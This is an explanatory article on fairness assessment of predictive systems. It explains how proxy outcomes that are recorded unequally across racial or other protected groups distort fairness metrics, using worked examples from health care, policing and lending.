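# Proxy outcomes in fairness assessment: what happens when the recorded outcome depends on race or another protected trait

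## What a fairness assessment compares, and why it needs a stand-in outcome

A fairness assessment, or fairness audit, checks whether a predictive system works differently for different groups of people. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, lenders to judge who will repay, and employers and universities to sort applicants. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability for which law or policy restricts discrimination.

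A fairness assessment uses a score or decision, a group, an outcome and a metric. The score is the number the system produces for each person, often a probability, and it becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold and acts on the scores above it. The protected attribute defines the group. The outcome records what later happened to the person, such as whether a patient fell ill or a borrower repaid, or what was already true of them, such as whether a tumour was malignant. The metric is the formula that combines these into one number per group, so that the assessor can compare the groups.

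Researchers have published mostly on the choice and design of metrics. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, reviewed work on clinical prediction models alone and found 62 fairness metrics in 41 papers. Researchers tend to give less thought to the outcome, perhaps because it is already recorded in the data. Of the 62 metrics, 47 require the recorded outcome, so any problem with it affects them too.

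### The main criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, but the textbook chapter *Classification* reduces them to three basic families. To state them, we write A for the group, R for the score, D for the decision and Y for the outcome, with a and b as two particular groups. D = 1 means that the system selects or flags the person, and Y = 1 means that the event in question happened. P(D = 1 | A = a) is then the share of group a that the system selects or flags.

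Demographic parity holds when the system selects the same share of every group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The formula for demographic parity does not include Y, so an assessor can compute it on the day of the decision, before anyone knows how things turned out. But the result does not depend on who gets selected within each group. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The company satisfies the criterion, but the carelessly chosen group later looks like a group of poor performers. According to *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), health researchers seldom use the criterion because many diseases really are more common in one group than another, as multiple sclerosis is among women.

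Error-rate parity holds when people with the same outcome have the same chance of selection, whatever their group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, the quantity is the true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. With y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. Some assessors require only one of these rates to be equal across groups, depending on which mistake does more harm. A false positive may mean an unneeded place in a care programme or a night in jail. The criterion treats the outcome as a measure of what people deserve. Y sorts people into what *Classification* calls "strata of equal claim to acceptance", and group membership should make no difference within a stratum.

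Sufficiency turns the condition round. It holds when people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Calibration within groups is slightly stronger than sufficiency. It also requires the shared outcome rate at each score to equal the score, so that in every group, one in five people with a score of 0.2 has the outcome. Scores that satisfy sufficiency can be made calibrated by relabelling them. If the assessor has only a yes-or-no decision, D replaces R, and the test is whether outcome rates match across groups, both among the people the system selected and among those it did not select.

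A model that learns to predict Y from plenty of data will often come close to sufficiency without any fairness constraint, provided the data allow it to tell the groups apart. *Classification* shows this with a standard model that predicts income from US census records. The model's scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. But the scores are calibrated to whichever Y the developers trained on, so satisfying sufficiency for that Y is rather weak evidence of anything beyond that calibration.

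### The criteria on two groups of 100

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) give an example with two groups of 100 people. In group a, 20 people have a medical condition; in group b, 30 do. A test correctly identifies 80% of the people who have the condition and 80% of those who don't. Suppose for now that the outcome column is perfect, so Y = 1 only for people who have the condition, and for all of them.

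| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition, flagged | 16 | 24 |
| Has the condition, not flagged | 4 | 6 |
| No condition, flagged | 16 | 14 |
| No condition, not flagged | 64 | 56 |

All three criteria follow from these eight numbers.

| Criterion | Quantity | Group a | Group b | Equal? | Uses the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged | 32/100 = 32% | 38/100 = 38% | No | No |
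| Error-rate parity | True positive rate | 16/20 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Error-rate parity | False positive rate | 16/80 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Condition rate among the flagged | 16/32 = 50% | 24/38 = 63% | No | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Condition rate among the unflagged | 4/68 = 6% | 6/62 = 10% | No | Yes |

So the test errs at the same rates in both groups, and yet a flag means a 50% chance of the condition in one group and a 63% chance in the other. The cause is the base rate, the share p of a group that has the outcome. Among flagged people the outcome rate is

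TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With both of those fixed, the result moves with p. To bring group b's flagged people down to 50%, the test would have to flag more of them, roughly 54 of the 100, and then group b's false positive rate nearly doubles, to about 39%. That repairs sufficiency and breaks error-rate parity.

The conflict is general. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that, unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have both the same average among positive cases in every group and the same average among negative cases in every group. *Classification* proves that, under mild conditions, no two of demographic parity, error-rate parity and sufficiency can hold together when base rates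 differ.

The base rates are also calculated from the Y column. An assessor who finds base rates of 20% and 30%, and concludes that the fairness criteria cannot all be met, is relying on that column both to calculate the rates and to check the criteria.

### Why the outcome is usually a stand-in

Real assessments rarely have a column as clean as the one in the example. The target outcome is what the decision-maker cares about, such as health need or reoffending. Often nobody observes it, so the assessor uses a proxy outcome, a recorded variable that stands in for the target.

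Some targets are missing from the data because they are abstract. Medical records don't measure how much care a person needs, so the developers of one commercial algorithm predicted health spending instead, although Gao and colleagues note that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally healthy white ones. Merit is also hard to observe, and a firm that wants to predict it typically uses its own past hiring decisions or ratings. Other targets are concrete but hidden. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes an actuary who works for a parole board and collects all the data her budget allows. She still cannot determine which earlier parolees reoffended, because some offenders escape detection and courts convict some innocent people, so she has to use arrests and convictions instead.

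Even outcomes that sound like plain facts often depend on how they are measured or defined. Health records list cancer diagnoses, which depend partly on who gets screened. Paulus and Kent point out that cancers doctors find by looking for them, such as thyroid and breast cancer, show inflated rates in affluent communities compared with underserved ones. A model that learned from those diagnoses could direct further screening to people who already get plenty of it, and the extra screening would produce more diagnoses to learn from. Loan default can also be defined in several ways. *Classification* bases its credit score example on Federal Reserve data that uses one reasonable definition, which is whether, within a set period, a person fell 90 days behind on at least one account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account.

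Theoretical work on fairness metrics usually gives little attention to this step. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as "future arrest" in their opening example, then call the outcome classes the "correct" answers. This doesn't affect the mathematics, which holds for any outcome Y, but it does harm when a reader mistakes a result about arrests for a result about crime.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) credits Jacobs and Wallach with arguing that many fairness failures arise from a mismatch between an abstract quality, such as risk or merit, and the variable that represents it in the data. Comparing metrics across groups will not reveal this mismatch. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that such comparisons do not directly address whether an algorithm predicts what its makers intended. *Classification* says that equal error rates on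 an inadequate outcome do "no good", and that where people cannot agree on an adequate one, it may be right to suspend this kind of machine learning for the task.

An assessor who uses only metrics without a Y, such as selection rates, doesn't have to trust a doubtful outcome, but also doesn't check whether the system finds the right people, which was the reason for the assessment in most of the settings above. Matos and colleagues partly favour this approach. They regard outcome-based metrics as justified when the recorded outcomes represent the population acceptably, and suggest that outcome-free metrics may suit better when the records encode inequities that the model should not reinforce. They also point out that a perfectly accurate model fails demographic parity whenever the condition is more common in one group.

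### Two other things called "proxy"

The fairness literature uses "proxy" in at least three ways, and a title may not make clear which one the paper is about. In the notation above, a proxy outcome replaces Y. "Proxy" can also mean a model input that carries information about A, or an estimate that replaces A.

When people talk about proxy discrimination, they usually mean that an input feature acts as a proxy for a protected trait. Tschantz analyses the stock example, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending". Deleting race from the data does little good if the zip code stays in, and deleting the zip code may not help much either, because many features that are each only faintly related to race or sex can together identify it with high accuracy. Tschantz also mentions proxies for outcomes. He grants that predicting reconviction in place of reoffending "could be called 'proxying'" and raises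 fairness concerns of its own, but he assumes for his purposes that everyone accepts the substitution.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, use "proxies" for features that correlate with a protected attribute and "label bias" for distorted outcomes. They measure the strength of the proxies by how well a classifier can predict the protected attribute from the rest of the data. In experiments on seven datasets, they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and made the group easier or harder to infer from the features. Removing people mattered less than the field had assumed, while distorted outcomes combined with strong proxy features could do far more damage. This makes sense because a model that can infer group membership can also learn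 that the group's recorded outcomes are less favourable. Ceccon and colleagues measured the damage on test data they had not altered, which is not available to an auditor whose only outcome is a distorted proxy.

Estimated race is a separate issue, which arises because assessors often do not know A. US law generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race for credit other than mortgages, so regulators testing for discrimination have had to infer it. The usual method combines the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname with that of the applicant's neighbourhood, and sometimes adds the first name. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that a poor estimate can make a model look either more or less biased than it is.

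Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, worked out what happens when an auditor puts estimated race into a regression, the standard tool for measuring a price gap between groups. Each coefficient becomes a mixture:

expected coefficient for label j = sum over true groups k of (share of people with label j who belong to k) × (true effect for k)

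They checked this on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using the race each voter reported at registration and average car insurance premiums by ZIP code, age and gender. Of the people the algorithm labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. Of those it labelled white, 11% were Black. The mislabelled people pull the two groups' averages closer together, and this mixing alone shrinks the gap in monthly premium between Black and white voters from 2.66 to 1.71.

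But when Xin and colleagues ran the regression on the actual premiums, the estimated Black–white gap was 3.42, larger than the true gap, while the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were somewhat too small. The algorithm's errors increase in racially homogeneous ZIP codes and correlate with the part of the premium that race does not explain, so a race label based partly on an address also captures some of the address's effect on the price. Even after adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated Black–white gap was 2.27, compared with 1.74 using self-reported race.

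An audit that uses estimated race can also miss a disparity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that predictions can be statistically independent of the most probable group label and still depend on the true group. In the simplest case, everyone in the population is more likely than not to be white, given the available data. The algorithm then labels everyone white, and the auditor has no second group to compare. Xin and colleagues would use such audits only as a diagnostic tool. They point to an alternative that avoids estimating race, in which a trusted third party holds the self-reported data and runs the comparison without telling the insurer anyone's race.

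## When a proxy outcome is entangled with a protected attribute

All proxy outcomes contain errors, many of which an assessor can tolerate. Errors distort a comparison between groups when they affect one group more than another. If doctors overlook an illness more often in Black patients than in white patients, the record makes Black patients look healthier than they are, and so does every metric calculated from it.

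### The definition

Write Y* for the target outcome and keep Y for the proxy. The proxy is entangled with the protected attribute if it still differs by group among people whose target outcome is the same:

P(Y = 1 | Y* = y, A = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Y* = y, A = b), for y = 1, y = 0 or both

In statistical terms, Y is not independent of A given Y*. For a yes-or-no outcome, let s be the share of true cases that appear in the record, and f the share of non-cases recorded by mistake. The proxy is entangled if s or f differs between the groups.

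A proxy can be entangled with a protected attribute through f, the cases wrongly counted, as well as through s, the cases that go missing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes an algorithm that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to use to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department instead used whether the claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. If disabled claimants make more honest mistakes than other people, perhaps because they have longer forms to fill in, this outcome is entangled with disability even if staff catch every real fraudster. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors differed systematically by disability and age.

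Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use the same condition for proxies that the target helps to cause, as illness leads to a diagnosis. They reverse the condition for proxies that come before the target. For example, high blood pressure might stand in for a later stroke, and the reversed condition requires people with the same blood pressure to have the same stroke rate in every group. A proxy can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose 45% of group a and 30% of group b need care, and clinics record 80% of those people in each group and nobody else. This proxy is not entangled, since s and f are each the same in both groups, but among people with no record, 14% of group a and 8% of group b need care. Diagnoses, arrests and fines come after the thing they stand for, so the condition that holds Y* fixed is the right one for them.

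The literature usually calls entanglement "label bias", but definitions vary. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses the term when an algorithm learns to predict any proxy of the true outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues reserve it for proxies whose relationship to the true outcome differs across groups. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a proxy can be poor without being entangled. If clinics recorded 60% of the people in need in both groups, true rates of 45% and 30% would be recorded as 27% and 18%. The record would badly understate need, but group a's recorded rate would still be one and a half times group b's.

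### Why correlation with the group is the wrong test

A natural shortcut is to check whether the proxy correlates with the protected attribute. This doesn't work in either direction.

Death correlates strongly with age because old people die more often. Where registration is good, officials record nearly every death, whatever the person's age, and almost never record one that didn't happen. So s is close to 1 and f is close to 0 in every age group, and recorded death is not entangled with age even though the two are correlated.

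For the other direction, let p be the share of a group that truly has the outcome. Then

recorded rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

A difference in s can cancel a difference in p. Suppose again that true need is 45% in group a and 30% in group b, but clinics now record 60% of the people in need in group a and 90% in group b. With 100 people in each group and no mistaken entries:

| | Group a | Group b |
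|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 45 | 30 |
| In need and on record | 27 | 27 |
| In need but not on record | 18 | 3 |
| Recorded rate | 27% | 27% |

The proxy is heavily entangled with group, although the correlation between the two is exactly zero. An assessor who sees equal base rates would conclude that the fairness criteria don't conflict in this population, and might accept a programme that enrols the same number from each group. The assessor can't tell from the recorded outcomes that the clinics have missed 18 people in group a.

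Finding them requires measuring the target separately from the record, at least in a sample. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, in several fields, and their studies show how a record comes to depend on a person's group.

### How the dependence arises

One cause is unequal access to the service that creates the record. In *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Qian, Li and Chen (2026) used a national survey of older Americans to classify 3,429 people as having dementia, whether or not a doctor had noticed it. They then searched these people's Medicare claims for a dementia diagnosis, from three years before the interview that first showed dementia to one year after it. They found one for 55.7% of white people, 49.1% of Black people and 46.1% of Hispanic people. Black and Hispanic Americans also have a higher risk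 of developing dementia, so, as in the table, the groups with more true cases have less complete records.

The racial gap stopped being statistically significant once Qian and colleagues adjusted for income and education. Education alone accounted for about 48% of the gap for Black people and 62% for Hispanic people. This doesn't make the claims safe to use, because the definition compares people with the same target outcome without also matching them on schooling and neighbourhood. An assessor who treats claims as the truth will undercount dementia among Black patients, whatever explains the gap.

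The problem extends beyond dementia. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the conditions that 134,513 Americans said they had with those in their health records. For 29 of 37 conditions, records lacked the diagnosis more often for people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Among people who reported hypertension, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those who had such trouble and 41% of the rest. These gaps are modest, and the study had to treat patients' own reports as correct. It also compared people by access to care rather than by race, although white participants were much more likely than Black or Hispanic participants to report no trouble getting care.

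Even people who reach a hospital may not get the same tests. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often label untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) writes this as a product, which in the present notation is

Y = Y* × T

where T is 1 if the doctor ordered the test and 0 if not. With an accurate test, s is simply the share of ill people whom doctors test. Test 60% of the ill people in one group and 90% in the other, and the result is the table above.

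In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared how often Black and white patients were tested in emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. They matched each Black patient's visit with a white patient's visit on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. In Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures, which help to diagnose serious infections, in 10.3% of white patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. They ordered tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in 17.2% of white patients' visits and 19.3% of Black patients' visits. The differences are small, and matched patients may still have differed in how ill they were. But the results show that the direction of the error can change from one test to the next, so an assessor can't assume that a hospital's records always understate illness in the same group.

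Doctors can also test one group too often. *A Retrospective Cohort Study of Disparities in Urine Drug Testing* covered 6,240 births at one academic medical center. Black patients had about twice the odds of being drug tested during pregnancy as white patients, but were no more likely to test positive. Anyone who treated a recorded drug test as a sign of drug use would overestimate drug use among Black patients in particular.

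Traffic enforcement in Florida provides some of the cleanest evidence, because a phone can measure a car's speed without a police officer. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 drivers for Lyft, the ride-hailing company. At the same speed, police were 24 to 33 percent more likely to cite a minority driver than a white one, and minority drivers paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. The groups did not discernibly differ in how they drove, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Citations therefore show a racial gap that is absent from the target, which is how people drive. This is the reverse of the 27% example. According to a Cato Institute brief on the research, insurers typically charge drivers more after a speeding citation,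 which means they use citations as a proxy for risky driving.

Those figures combine the decision to stop a car with the decision about what to write down. *A Few Bad Apples* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) isolates the second decision. Goncalves explains in *Racial Bias in Policing* that the fine in most Florida counties is $135 at 9 miles per hour over the limit and $205 at 10 over. Officers often lower a driver's fine by writing 9 on the ticket when the true figure was higher. Quartz reported that about 35% of white drivers' tickets were for exactly 9 over, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Part of that difference is regional, since officers in some places are more lenient with everyone. After allowing for other differences, Goncalves and Mello still found that minority drivers were less likely to get the discount, and they estimated that 42% of officers discriminate. An analyst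 who uses these tickets will therefore be working with recorded speeds that are wrong more often for white drivers.

A record can depend on the group even when no human judgement is involved. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models that England's National Health Service had lent to COVID patients for use at home. They compared readings from 903 intensive care patients with arterial blood samples, which give the true level, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on ethnicity. Readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

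A threshold magnifies the effect of this seemingly small difference. The home scheme told patients to seek help at 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin, depending on the model. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker. Both s and f in the definition were therefore lower for patients with darker skin, and each difference makes low oxygen look less common among them. The exact rates may differ for patients at home, who are less ill than those in intensive care.

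### Outcomes that exist only for some people

In the cases so far, everyone has a recorded outcome, but some of the records are wrong. Often, though, an outcome can be recorded only if someone makes a particular decision about the person. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call these outcomes "selective labels" in *Ground(less) Truth*. Courts see re-arrests only among defendants whom judges release, and child welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for families they investigate.

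The target in such cases is hypothetical, because a judge wants to know what a defendant would do if released, and nobody can observe this for defendants who stay in jail. Suppose police would re-arrest 30 out of 100 defendants in each of two groups if judges released them all. Judges release 80 people from group a, including 20 of the 30 who would be re-arrested. They are stricter with group b and release only the 50 who seem safest, including 5 of the 30. Among released defendants, the re-arrest rate is then 25% in group a and 10% in group b. If the analyst keeps the jailed defendants in the data and counts them as not re-arrested, the rates are 20% and 5%. Either way, the group that judges treated more harshly looks safer, although the true rates are equal. With the second method, the proxy fits the definition directly, because s is 20/30 in group a and 5/30 in group b.

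Helping families causes a similar problem. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, wanted to estimate the risk to a child before the county intervenes. But for families that received help, the data record what happened afterwards. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models built on such data underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from intervention. If one group has received more help than another, its recorded risk will fall further below the risk it would face without help.

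This source of entanglement is harder to correct than a faulty instrument. A researcher can draw blood to check an oximeter, but can't observe the same defendant both jailed and released. Estimates therefore depend on assumptions about why the judge released one person and not another. Guerdan and colleagues warn that standard causal methods can't fully correct the recorded outcomes when the judge acted on information missing from the data.

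### Real differences with unjust causes

Groups can truly differ in the target because of past injustice, and the definition has to allow for this. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, note that Black, Indigenous, rural and lower-income Americans are more likely to have hypertension and heart failure, and attribute this to structural inequities in society and health care. If clinics measured everybody's blood pressure equally well, the recorded outcome would still show more hypertension in these groups, but it would not be entangled.

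I think the verdict is right, at least for care, though some readers will feel that it excuses the injustice. A developer who treated the gap as an error and shrank it would take treatment away from the people whom the injustice had already made ill.

Lending is a harder case. Suppose a group defaults more often because employers long kept its members out of secure jobs. An accurate record of defaults is not entangled, but a bank that uses it to refuse loans still adds to the original wrong.

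## Why a system can pass on the proxy and fail on the target

Suppose groups W and B each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom need care. Clinics record that need for 90% of the people who have it in group W and 60% in group B. They never record need in someone who doesn't have it, and the tool doesn't influence what they record. In the notation above, s is 0.9 in group W and 0.6 in group B, and f is 0 in both.

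A tool flags 250 people in each group for extra help, of whom 200 need it and 50 don't. It is equally accurate in both groups, and because need is equally common in both, it satisfies demographic parity, error-rate parity and sufficiency all at once. But an assessor who has only the clinics' records sees this:

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, need on record | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged, nothing on record | 70 | 130 |
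| Not flagged, need on record | 90 | 60 |
| Not flagged, nothing on record | 660 | 690 |

The metrics then come out as follows.

| Metric | True value, both groups | Group W on the record | Group B on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of flags confirmed | 80% | 72% | 48% |
| Need among the unflagged | 13.3% | 12% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
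| False positive rate | 7.1% | 9.6% | 15.9% |

More than half of the flags in group B look like mistakes, so the assessor would probably conclude that the tool flags people in that group too readily.

### Correcting a tool that was already fair

The obvious way to equalize the measured false positive rates is to set a stricter threshold for group B, but this can leave more people in need without care. Suppose it cuts the flags there from 250 to 150, and four in five of the remaining flags are still correct. The tool now flags 120 people in need and 30 others. Of these 150 people, 78 have nothing on record, so the measured false positive rate is 78/820, or 9.5%, in line with group W. But 80 people in group B who need care have lost it, and the tool now finds 40% of the people in need in group B, compared with 67% in group W.

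Choosing which flags to remove more carefully would not avoid this. Even if the developers could remove exactly the 50 mistaken flags, group B's measured false positive rate would be 80/820, or 9.8%, still above group W's 9.6%. The 80 remaining "false positives" are all people in need whom the clinics missed, so removing any more flags to lower the rate would deny help to someone who needs it.

The share of confirmed flags is even harder to equalise. It can't exceed 60% in group B, because clinics have recorded only 60% of the need there. A tool that flagged all 300 people in need and nobody else would fail the comparisons of both confirmed flags (90% in group W and 60% in group B) and false positive rates (4% and 15%).

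### A score that passes and is unfair

The same records can also hide real unfairness. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated to the record in both groups, so that 45% of people with a score of 0.45 have a recorded need. If clinics record 90% of true need in group W and 60% in group B, regardless of score, the true share in need at that score is 0.45/0.9 = 50% in group W and 0.45/0.6 = 75% in group B. A hospital that offers help at scores of 0.45 and above therefore requires a much higher probability of need from people in group B. If the hospital raised the threshold above 0.6, nobody in group B could qualify, even if they were certain to need care.

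Developers can produce a score that passes on the proxy and fails on the target by trying to be fair. Suppose 100 people in each group have identical symptoms and 50 in each group need care. Clinics record that need for 45 people in group W and 30 in group B. A model without the group variable gives all 200 people a score of 75/200, or 0.375. These scores treat equal need equally, but they fail the calibration check against recorded need, where the rates are 45% and 30%. Adding the group variable changes the scores to 0.45 for group W and 0.30 for group B, which pass the check. With a threshold of 0.4, everyone in group W then gets help and nobody in group B does. Mhasawade and colleagues warn about this fix and found the same pattern in synthetic insurance data.

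Leaving out the group variable is not a reliable safeguard either. Ceccon and colleagues kept the protected attribute out of their models' inputs. When they changed 20% of women's high incomes to low ones in the training data for a census task, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Changing all of them raised it to 0.55. The same changes to Black defendants' favourable outcomes in a reoffending dataset had no significant effect. The other features predicted sex in the census data much better than they predicted race in the reoffending data.

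### The rule behind both results

If recording depends only on a person's need and group, the earlier formula for the recorded rate also holds among people whom the tool treats alike, such as everyone it flagged or everyone with the same score. The recorded rate among them is s × q + f × (1 − q), where q is the true share in need, or s × q when there are no false records. For the flagged people, q is 80% in both groups, so the recorded rates are 72% and 48%. For the calibrated score, the recorded rate is 45% in both groups, so q must differ. When s differs between groups and f is zero, a tool therefore can't satisfy sufficiency on both the record and the target, except in the trivial case where nobody it treats alike needs care.

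Error rates behave differently because they begin with people who have the same outcome. Let p be the share of the group in need, and TPR and FPR the tool's true error rates. The true positive rate on the record is

(s × p × TPR + f × (1 − p) × FPR) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

If f is zero, s and p cancel and only TPR remains. The recorded cases are then effectively a random sample of the true cases, so the tool finds the same fraction of recorded cases as of true cases. This is why the true positive rate stayed at 66.7% in both groups.

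Suppose clinics also wrongly record need for 70 of the 700 people in group B who don't need care. The tool flagged 5 of those 70, so group B's measured true positive rate falls to 125/250, or 50%, and the tool appears to miss a larger share of the people recorded as needing care in group B than in group W.

The false positive rate on the record is

((1 − s) × p × TPR + (1 − f) × (1 − p) × FPR) / ((1 − s) × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

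The measured false positive rate is the share of people with no recorded need whom the tool flags. Some of these people don't need care, and others have needs that the clinics missed, so the measured rate is a weighted average of the tool's flag rates for the two. Any tool better than chance flags people with missed needs more often than people who don't need care. The measured rate is therefore higher than the true false positive rate, and if the demographic groups are otherwise alike, it is highest in the group with the most missing records.

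### When the flag affects the record

The discussion so far has assumed that the tool doesn't influence what clinics record, but in practice a flag often changes what happens next. It might prompt a doctor to look more closely and find a problem, or it might lead to help that prevents the event that would have been recorded, as when support for a family keeps a child out of foster care.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied tools that predict reoffending, where the recorded outcome is arrest. To account for people who reoffend without being arrested, they split these hidden cases into those the tool flagged and those it didn't. Changing the split changes the metrics, even if the total number of hidden cases stays the same.

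In each row below, the tool is the same and clinics record 180 of the 300 people in need in Group B.

| Recording in group B | Recorded need, flagged / unflagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag has no effect | 120 / 60 | 67% | 16% | 48% |
| The flag prompts a closer look | 160 / 20 | 89% | 11% | 64% |
| The flag brings help that prevents the event | 90 / 90 | 50% | 20% | 36% |

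The measured true positive rate, which was accurate in the previous example, can now be anywhere from 50% to 89% for a tool that finds 67% of the people in need. Depending on what clinics do with the flags, an assessor could conclude that the tool works better or worse for group B than for group W.

Fogliato and colleagues show that, if every recorded case is real, the measured true positive rate is too high whenever the tool is less likely to flag an unrecorded case than a recorded one. They expect this to be usual in criminal justice, where they consider it unrealistic to assume that every case within a racial group is equally likely to be recorded. They also derive bounds for when nobody knows how many of the unrecorded cases the tool flagged.

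For a tool that is better than chance, the measured values compare with the true ones like this:

| Metric | Some cases missing at random within each group | False records as well | Cases missing, and the flag affects which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| True positive rate | Correct | Too low | Too low or too high |
| False positive rate | Too high | Too high | Too low or too high |
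| Share of flags confirmed | Too low | Too low or too high | Too low, unless every flagged case is on record |

The third column also assumes that false records are random within each group.

### What a pass or a fail on the proxy reveals

An assessor usually doesn't know the values of s and f, and has to judge from the proxy result alone whether the system passes on the target. Mhasawade and colleagues work out when this is possible for sufficiency, and the answer depends on whether the target causes the proxy or the reverse.

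Suppose first that illness causes the diagnosis, and that doctors diagnose equally ill people at the same rate in both groups. If the groups are equally ill at every score, they will also have equal diagnosis rates at every score. So if diagnosis rates differ at some score, illness must differ too, and a system that fails on the proxy also fails on the target.

Passing on the proxy is weaker evidence than passing on the target, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. By the formula above, the gap on the record is (s − f) times the gap on the target. If doctors diagnose 50% of ill people (s) and wrongly diagnose 40% of healthy ones (f), a true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 2 points, which an assessor with a modest sample could easily miss.

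When the proxy causes the target, as high blood pressure can cause a stroke, passing on the proxy can guarantee passing on the target. Suppose that people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke in both groups. If the groups also have the same blood pressure at every score, they must have the same stroke rate at every score. Failing on the proxy is weaker evidence about the target, because a difference in blood pressure matters little if blood pressure has little effect on strokes.

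If the proxy breaks the condition for its type, neither a pass nor a fail on the proxy guarantees anything about the target. A score that passes on the proxy usually fails on the target, as with the score of 0.45. A fail shows very little, because a tool that is fair on need can fail on the record, as in the worked example, and so can a tool that neglects group B.

| Proxy | If the score passes on the proxy | If the score fails on the proxy |
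|---|---|---|
| Caused by the target, same recording in each group | Passes on the target, given extra assumptions | Fails on the target |
| Caused by the target, recording differs by group | Fails on the target, given extra assumptions | Nothing follows |
| Causes the target, same effect in each group | Passes on the target | Fails on the target, given extra assumptions |
| Causes the target, effect differs by group | Fails on the target, given extra assumptions | Nothing follows |

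The extra assumptions mostly rule out coincidences. Suppose clinics record 90% of true need in group W, with no false records. In group B, they record 60% of true need and falsely record need for 10% of the people who don't need care. Where true need is 25% in both groups, both have a recorded rate of 22.5%. A score could pass on both the record and the target there, even though the clinics record need unequally. Statisticians use the term "faithfulness" for the assumption that such cancellations don't occur. Mhasawade and colleagues say their rules need a version of faithfulness with further conditions on how the proxy and the score behave, but they leave the exact statement to future work.

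Their rules without extra assumptions also require that the model's input features affect a diagnosis only by affecting the illness. Education probably breaks this requirement for dementia, since it accounted for much of the racial gap in recorded diagnoses. If a model uses education as an input, its scores may be related to who gets a diagnosis as well as to who is ill, so failing on the diagnoses no longer proves that the model fails on dementia.

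Mhasawade and colleagues checked the rules in a simulation, where the true outcome is known. For each of four causal structures, they generated 10,000 cases, used half to train a separate model for each proxy and for the true outcome, and tested the models on the rest. Every model was given the group variable. They compared how often each outcome occurred in the two groups at the same score.

In one structure, the true outcome caused three proxies. Two were noisy, but equally so for both groups. The third was heavily entangled with group membership. According to the formulas that generated it, it was positive for 82% of true cases and 50% of non-cases in one group, and for 98% and 90% in the other. The model trained on the entangled proxy passed on that proxy but failed on the true outcome and on both other proxies. It failed by more on the less noisy of those two, as expected if noise shrinks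 the gap. The model trained on the true outcome passed on the two noisy proxies and failed on the entangled one.

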